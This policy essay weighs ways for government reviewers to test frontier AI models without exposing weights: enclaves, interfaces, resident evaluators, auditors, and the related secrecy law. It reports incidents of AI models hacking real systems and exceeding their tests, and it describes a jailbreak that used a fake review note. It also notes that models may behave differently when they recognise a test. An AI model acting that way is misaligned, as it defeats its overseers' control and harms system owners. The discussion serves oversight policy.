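More than a dozen courts changed their procedures for highly sensitive documents in the summer of 2025, and some went back to paper. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025) reported that by late September, more than 20 courts had issued orders that let lawyers file sealed documents electronically but barred anyone from viewing them electronically. A judge can read a brief on paper, but a government tester who kept model weights on a disconnected drive would still have to load them onto powerful computers to learn anything about the model.

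### How secure the weights would have to be

Leaving the weights with the developer does not make them safe either. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

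Even so, a developer's weak security is a poor reason to give the government a copy of the weights. The developer needs its own copy to run its business, so a second copy gives thieves another target without removing the first.

The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

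- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- Level 3: criminal gangs and dishonest insiders.
- Level 4: the routine operations of leading state hacking groups.
- Level 5: the operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority.

RAND advises developers to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer employees access to them, and harden the software through which everyone else uses the model. Level 5 would also require isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave them. With these limits, a thief would need a long time to copy a leading model's weights, which fill very large files. RAND expected this work to take years and to need help from national security agencies.

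Developers seem well short of that. Mehta (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic below Level 3.

No government testing body appears to have published a rating on RAND's scale. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been fairly open about its weaknesses. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the models that went beyond their test in July started three days before the institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems. General security monitoring detected the data, because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch tests as they ran. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. On October 1, AISI published an update on its security changes and "the work that remains".

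Classified American facilities are probably more secure, since they are designed to keep out foreign intelligence services. But in 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, the agency that now decides which AI models are "covered". A developer could reasonably doubt that any government site would keep its weights safe for as long as they remained dangerous.

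### Testing through the developer's interface

The simplest alternative is for the tester to use the model through an application programming interface, as business customers do. The tester sends a question or task to the developer's computers, which run the model and return its answer without revealing the weights. The developer can see both the questions and the answers unless it agrees not to record them.

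This is enough for testers to measure how well a model finds software flaws, give it long tasks that require other programs, and try thousands of ways around its safeguards. They can examine the model's internal calculations or retrain it only if the developer offers those services. They also have to take the developer's word that the model behind the interface is the one it will sell.

Testing through an interface also exposes the questions to the developer. If they end up in the training data of a later model, its scores will rise even if its abilities have not improved. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A contract can forbid the developer to train on the questions, but an employee may still include them by accident. Government testers may also have classified questions that they cannot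 show the developer.

A developer can also offer the same connection to a version with fewer safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests, and the developer can switch them off for a single account. Other refusals come from the model's training, so removing them requires a different set of weights, which can still stay on the developer's computers. Developers often provide CAISI with versions that have reduced or no safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026).

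A version of the model without safeguards shows testers roughly what a thief could do after stealing the weights and removing the safeguards. It does not show how well the safeguards work, so testers also need the version that the public will use. Even with both versions, they cannot see inside the model. The login details for an unrestricted account are worth stealing, but if someone steals them, the developer can close the account.

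### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read, protects both the weights and the test questions. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the enclave's software so that outsiders can check which programs will handle their data.

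Suppose Cedar, the invented AI developer, wants to let CAISI run a secret test on its best model. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes open-source software called PySyft for this purpose. The test would go as follows:

1. Cedar or CAISI rents a suitable computer from a cloud company and starts the enclave. Whoever does this can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
2. Both check that the signed fingerprint matches the software they agreed to use.
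3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each supplies a fake version of its material for the other to practice with.
4. Cedar uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. CAISI uploads its questions and the code that scores the answers.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide passages, provided that software confirms the hidden code calls only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
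6. When both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

Cedar never sees the questions, CAISI never sees the weights, and the cloud company sees neither. Breaking this protection would require the cloud company and the chip maker to work together, or someone to find a flaw in the chip or software.

In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from this type of chip using less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the computer, so an enclave in a government building would still expose Cedar's weights to a dishonest technician.

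An enclave can also support tests that an interface cannot. CAISI's code runs next to the weights, so it could measure the model's internal calculations and release only a summary. But Cedar has to approve the code each time, because a program that released those calculations in bulk might reveal how Cedar built the model. Enclaves are therefore better for planned tests than for open-ended exploration, in which each test depends on the result of the last.

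### The enclave pilots

OpenMined first tried the idea with the British institute and Anthropic in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial that used no secrets from either organization. GPT-2, an old model whose weights anyone can download, stood in for an Anthropic model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions replaced the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100, a processor widely used for AI, in Microsoft's cloud.

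Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so human approval took most of the time, even with nothing at stake. The trial also left the model's design visible to the outside researcher, which a developer would not accept for a new model.

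CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will study ways to test AI systems while keeping the models, data or questions confidential. The announcement includes no results and does not name a developer that will supply a model. The Federal Technology Transfer Act governs this type of agreement, so it should protect secrets that OpenMined supplies. A developer that lent a model to the project might need its own agreement to get the same protection.

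On August 27, 2026, Google announced the first test with real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the problem to a student seeing the exam questions in advance. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before.

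The enclave ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI staff encrypted the questions, then decrypted the model's answers and graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or responses. The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure, not the model's safety.

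The testers had weaker protection than the general design provides. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's code was proprietary and would have been too much work to rewrite, so the testers could not inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the enclave's software to check its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the report containing it.

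The choice of cloud made this worse. An enclave's protection assumes that the cloud company will not conspire against users, but Google owned both the cloud and the model. The testers were therefore partly trusting the model's owner not to look at their questions. A government reviewer with classified questions would probably want a cloud company that does not own the model, as in the 2024 trial.

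Size is another limit, because leading models are too large for one processor and an enclave for them would have to cover many connected machines. The 2024 report warned that the timing of messages between those machines could leak information about the model. The computing overhead is apparently small (both reports cite a figure below 5%), so the harder problems are engineering and the time people spend on contracts and code reviews.

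### Government evaluators inside the laboratory

Reviewers can also inspect the weights where the developer keeps them. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing government evaluators inside AI laboratories. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants.

An evaluator at Cedar would work on Cedar's computers, using an account that lets them run the model and study its internal calculations but not export the weights. If the terms allowed it, the evaluator could also retrain a copy on Cedar's premises, read the training records and question the engineers. An evaluator who is there every day could check that the model Cedar tested is the one it releases. Evaluators could do only some of this through an enclave and none of it through an interface.

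The evaluator would see more of Cedar's secrets than any remote tester, but Cedar's staff would see nearly everything the evaluator did, so it would be hard to hide a test from them. Classified tests would need a secure room and staff with clearances. An enclave on the premises could hide the questions, but the evaluator would still depend on Cedar for computers and help. An official who spends years among the same engineers may also become reluctant to criticize them. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant.

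On-site inspection gives developers a legal advantage because FOIA covers only agency records. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a private research group's data were not agency records, even though the government had funded the research and had a right to obtain them. Documents that an evaluator reads at Cedar and leaves there would probably be outside FOIA for the same reason. The evaluator's notes and reports would be agency records, so the agency could withhold them only under an exemption.

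The evaluator would also remember Cedar's training methods. The Trade Secrets Act forbids a federal employee to disclose them, but the ban would be hard to enforce against someone who later joins a competitor. The weights are safer in this respect because nobody can memorize them.

### Outside auditors

The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, relies on outside auditors instead of government officials. Cedar would choose an auditing organization, pay it and sign a confidentiality contract with it. The auditor would read Cedar's records, interview its staff and check its security controls before writing a report. The government would see the report, or the part of it Cedar had agreed to share.

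An auditor can check whether Cedar ran the tests it describes, who has had access to the weights, and whether engineers fixed the weaknesses that earlier tests found. If the contract allows it, the auditor can also run new tests using any of the methods above. But government officials cannot follow up on a worrying answer themselves, and an auditor without security clearances cannot use classified tests.

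This arrangement keeps most of Cedar's secrets out of government files, where FOIA requesters and congressional committees could obtain them. Cedar can also sue an auditor that breaks the contract, a remedy that section 7A(h) does not provide. Damages would do little to repair the harm if an auditor lost the weights, so Cedar should require the auditor to work on Cedar's premises, as the Illinois AI law allows for unredacted documents.

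The obvious weakness is that Cedar pays for the audit and can hire a more lenient auditor next year. A government agency could reduce this problem by assigning auditors or approving a list of them, but then Cedar would no longer be arranging the audit entirely on its own.

### Whether some tests need the weights

Many researchers, including Casper and colleagues in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), think that testing a model only through its answers is too shallow. Testers who can see a model's internal calculations can work out which changes to a request will defeat its safeguards, rather than guessing as they must with only an interface. Retraining the model can uncover dangerous abilities that it does not normally show. A model might also behave well because it has recognized a test, and its answers alone may not reveal this.

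Trask and colleagues list several tests that call for access to a model's weights. Testers may look for patterns in the model's internal calculations, or alter those calculations and see how its behavior changes. They may also measure the exact probability the model gives to each possible next word, or rerun a test offline to confirm the result. Interfaces rarely allow all of these tests, so reviewers who have only an interface could miss a serious danger, or overestimate one if they cannot tell why the model gave an alarming answer.

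Such tests require the testing program to run where the weights are, but the tester does not need to own a copy. Casper and colleagues similarly suggested that developers could offer deeper access remotely or in secure facilities. The European Commission's new rules already provide for such access. An on-site evaluator could do nearly everything on Trask's list, and testers could use an enclave for the parts they can plan in advance.

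This reply seems right for most tests, but it assumes that the developer provides good access without long delays. Researchers who use sensitive data already have to work in secure rooms and accept limits on the questions they may ask. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine outside scrutiny will need simpler bureaucratic procedures and technical systems that can handle many reviews. Without them, a reviewer limited to 30 days could spend much of that time waiting for approvals.

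A reviewer has a stronger case for holding the weights when it suspects the developer of cheating. Cedar could load a safer model into the enclave than the one it sells, and the tests in the enclave would then run on the wrong model. Cedar could address this by publishing a fingerprint of the weights before the test and letting an inspector check it against the model customers use.

That would not help with a classified test that has to run on an isolated government network that Cedar's computers cannot connect to. The government would then need the weights on its own machines, at least during the test, and would have to protect them from the same foreign intelligence services that want to steal them from Cedar.

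## What AI developers have given reviewers and what they fear

AI developers have let US government testers examine their models since 2024, although no statute like section 7A(h) protects what the testers learn. The government can therefore get some access without a secrecy law, but such a law might persuade developers to share more.

### The CAISI agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum provided for access to major new models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. If so, neither company could have sued over a broken promise of secrecy, though a written promise could still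 count as an assurance of privacy under Exemption 4.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The total does not show how deeply CAISI examined each model.

Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part in CAISI's evaluations. They also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group whose founding members in 2024 included the Department of Defense and the NSA. A developer that gives CAISI access to its model may therefore also be giving access to military and intelligence officials, without the waiver that merger review would require.

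The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings, but NIST's announcement does not explain how a model gets there. If the network is isolated, the weights could be on a machine owned by the government or by a cloud company with a classified data center. In the second case, the developer might keep some control. If any weights have left a developer's own systems, classified testing is the most likely reason, but no public account confirms that any have.

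### What the testers received

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company shared with the American and British testers. Anthropic gave them several versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, and early versions of its classifiers. It also gave them documents on how the safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses, and its detailed rules on prohibited requests. The testers could see the score a classifier gave each attempt, which showed them whether an attack was getting closer to success.

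With this help, they found that a request could get past the classifiers if it included a false note that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic fixed that weakness. Another attack disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of blocking just that method.

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws and combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time. It could have let an intruder control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

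The British institute received prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, versions of its models without some of the usual refusals, and internal policies on biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning that OpenAI's monitoring models produced before flagging or clearing a conversation. OpenAI turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts so the testers could continue after an attack that would have got an ordinary user banned.

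Much of this was sensitive, but neither company's account mentions handing over weights, training data or training methods, and neither mentions a legal guarantee of secrecy.

Developers also got access to government testers' knowledge of weapons and intelligence work, which few companies can hire for, whereas a merging company gets only a decision in return for its filing. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, and has used it on real Claude conversations, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

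Self-interest may explain what developers have chosen to share. Showing testers how a safeguard works helps the developer repair it. Full training details would help officials understand a model, and perhaps predict the next one, but would help the developer much less. Confidentiality would reduce the risk of sharing those details but would not give the developer a reason to share them.

### Conditions the developers name

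Developers have publicly said more about which information they want to protect than about what law should protect it. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would limit access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs required it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to give governments, "as appropriate", details that were too sensitive to publish. This wording let the companies decide what to share in confidence.

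In its March 2025 comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, Google opposed disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets, let competitors copy its products, or show attackers how to get around its safeguards. A secrecy clause could address much of this objection if the information went only to the government.

In its comments that month, OpenAI instead proposed a voluntary partnership that would give the government access and knowledge and give companies relief from hundreds of proposed state AI laws. OpenAI still wants the federal government to lead, and its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues for a stronger CAISI to test the most advanced systems. OpenAI's joint comments with Anthropic and Google on the 2026 framework were reportedly about A/B testing.

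Developers also want some parts of a test made public. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for evaluations to disclose which system the testers examined, what tools it could use, and how they drew out and checked its abilities. A complete ban on publication would prevent these disclosures unless the developer could consent to release.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the May 2026 agreements and praised CAISI as the right place for voluntary work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. A company that cooperates voluntarily has some protection that merging companies lack, because it can refuse to send more reports if the reviewer leaks one.

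These statements are only weak evidence that developers care little about legal secrecy, because companies write policy papers to influence legislators and would normally settle confidentiality terms in private. But the statements suggest that a provision copied from section 7A(h) would be only one item in a negotiation that also covers state laws, release dates and the right to refuse.

### When the reader can also sue

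Section 7A(h) lets the antitrust agencies use a merger filing against the companies that sent it. CAISI has no comparable power to sue developers, but other parts of the government do.

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation it had started that summer (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to engage constructively (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

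Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that people at other AI companies received such demands too. In its stock market listing documents, Anthropic warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. It said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

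Anthropic's warning was about what the government might do to the company, which the FTC's confidentiality rules don't limit.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force. A week before the demands went out, the force announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix the cause. Ferguson therefore helps run the reporting system while leading an agency that can sue over what companies report. A company's lawyers may advise it to report the minimum for this reason.

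But nothing public indicates that the FTC obtained anything from CAISI or built its case on confidential reports. Anthropic had announced in July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. The FTC could have learned enough from the news to start asking questions.

States are a further risk. Several subpoenaed OpenAI in June over the safety of its users, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). On the day of the FTC's demands, a group of state attorneys general sued the company for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. A federal reviewer's report on the safeguards at issue would be useful evidence for the states. A provision copied from section 7A(h) would help, because *Mattox* and *Lieberman* would let the reviewer refuse to share the report with them.

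In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can make a supplier lose its defense business, after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". The dispute had nothing to do with confidential documents. White House officials also forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of concerns about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes both episodes.

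A developer could conclude that technical testers cannot protect it from the rest of the government. CAISI's independence has since become more doubtful. By November 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center had also stopped publishing its research, so developers have less reason to fear publicity from it, though they have more reason to wonder who reads its reports.

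Yet Anthropic kept cooperating. SecureWorld reported in May that Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently renegotiated their agreements with CAISI, two months after the Pentagon's designation. Fear of the government evidently did not end access to the models. It may even have encouraged cooperation, because a company in a dispute with Washington has good reason not to start another by turning away government testers.

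A use restriction would address the fear more directly than secrecy, but it would have limits too. If Cedar, the invented AI developer, gave CAISI a report on a failed safety test and the law forbade CAISI to pass it to the FTC, the FTC would not learn of the test through the review. But it could still demand Cedar's own copy of the report. Only a limit on enforcement itself would keep the FTC from acting on the failed test.

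### Why merging companies file

Merger filings cannot show whether secrecy makes companies more willing to share information, because closing a reportable deal without filing is illegal. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per day, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States 2026 HSR notification thresholds announced* (2026). For Alder, the invented hospital software company, a year of violation could cost about $19.4 million.

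The figure normally rises with inflation each January, and Bracewell expected it to rise again (*FTC announces HSR notification threshold and filing fee increases for 2026*). But a government shutdown kept officials from producing the October 2025 price data needed for the calculation. In April, the White House budget director canceled the increase and told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

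Confidentiality might still affect how candid a filing is, but Automatic Data Processing left out its marketing plan despite both section 7A(h) and the daily penalty. Of the plan's possible readers, the FTC itself had the most power to use it against the company.

### Voluntary programs with secrecy by law

Voluntary programs are a better test. In 2016 CISA opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which participants exchange warnings such as the addresses of malicious computers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects what companies report through it. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

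| Year | Non-federal participants | Federal participants | Threat indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 155 | 33 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 252 | 52 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 18 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 71 | 17 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 18 | 10.3 million |

The Act's protections stayed in force throughout, so they cannot explain both the rise and the fall. Federal and non-federal participation each dropped by about 65% between 2020 and 2024, even though federal agencies don't need protection from lawsuits. Participants probably left for reasons other than legal risk.

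The inspector general blamed weak recruitment by CISA. Officials also said that software vendors provided poor support and that participants found the warnings hard to sort by industry. FedScoop reported that one large federal contributor left in 2022 over unspecified security concerns about transferring its data. The recovery in 2024 depended on a single cybersecurity company, which supplied 89% of the warnings in the public collection. Only ten of the 135 participants the inspector general contacted replied, so companies' own reasons remain unclear.

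Legal protection may still have been necessary to get the service started. Before the Act, companies and other non-federal bodies had no readily available way to share threat information, according to *Implementation of CISA 2015*, a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. When the Act was about to expire in September 2025, business groups warned about losing its safeguards (CyberScoop), which suggests that the safeguards mattered to them.

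The comparison with AI is imperfect because most of these warnings describe an attacker, and CISA removes the sender's name. A closer match is protected critical infrastructure information, a category Congress created in 2002 for what companies tell the Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in systems such as power grids. The law exempts this information from federal and state public records requests and, if the company submitted it in good faith, bars its use in civil lawsuits without the company's consent. Officials who knowingly leak it can go to prison. As written, the law offers an AI developer more protection than section 7A(h) does.

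Companies were slow to use the program. It had received about 290 submissions by January 2006, roughly two years after it opened, according to a GAO report that April. GAO found that companies still wanted to know what information the government needed, how officials would use it, who would see it and what the companies would gain. The count is too old to describe the program today, but it shows that a strong statute did not immediately bring in much information.

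Aviation has had more success by keeping reports away from the regulator. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licenses, generally does not use the reports for enforcement unless they involve a crime or an accident. Pilots may also avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. The program has received more than two million reports. A pilot describing a missed altitude has much less at stake than a company describing a dangerous product. But the program gives pilots a reason to report and sends their reports to an agency that cannot punish them, and a copy of section 7A(h) would do neither for AI developers.

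### Each fear against each kind of information

The table marks where a copy of section 7A(h) would improve on existing law. It is based on the assumptions that courts would read the copy as they read the original in *Mattox* and *Lieberman*, and that the test results come from the developer. The copy would need additional wording to cover results that government staff produce.

| Fear | Weights | Training details | Test results |
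|---|---|---|---|
| Release after a public request | A little: Exemption 4 probably covers them already | Yes: protection would last after their commercial value fades | Yes: it would cover dangerous results with no commercial value |
| Publication by officials | A little: the Trade Secrets Act already applies | A little, for the same reason | Yes: it would cover results that are not business secrets |
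| Sharing with states, other departments or foreign governments | Yes: the developer would have to consent | Yes | Yes |
| Demands from Congress | No | No | No |
| Disclosure in a court case | No: a judge's protective order matters more | No | No |
| Enforcement against the developer | No | No | No: this is where a use restriction matters most |
| Government use for other purposes, such as hacking | No | No | No |
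| Theft | No: keeping the weights with the developer helps more | No | No |
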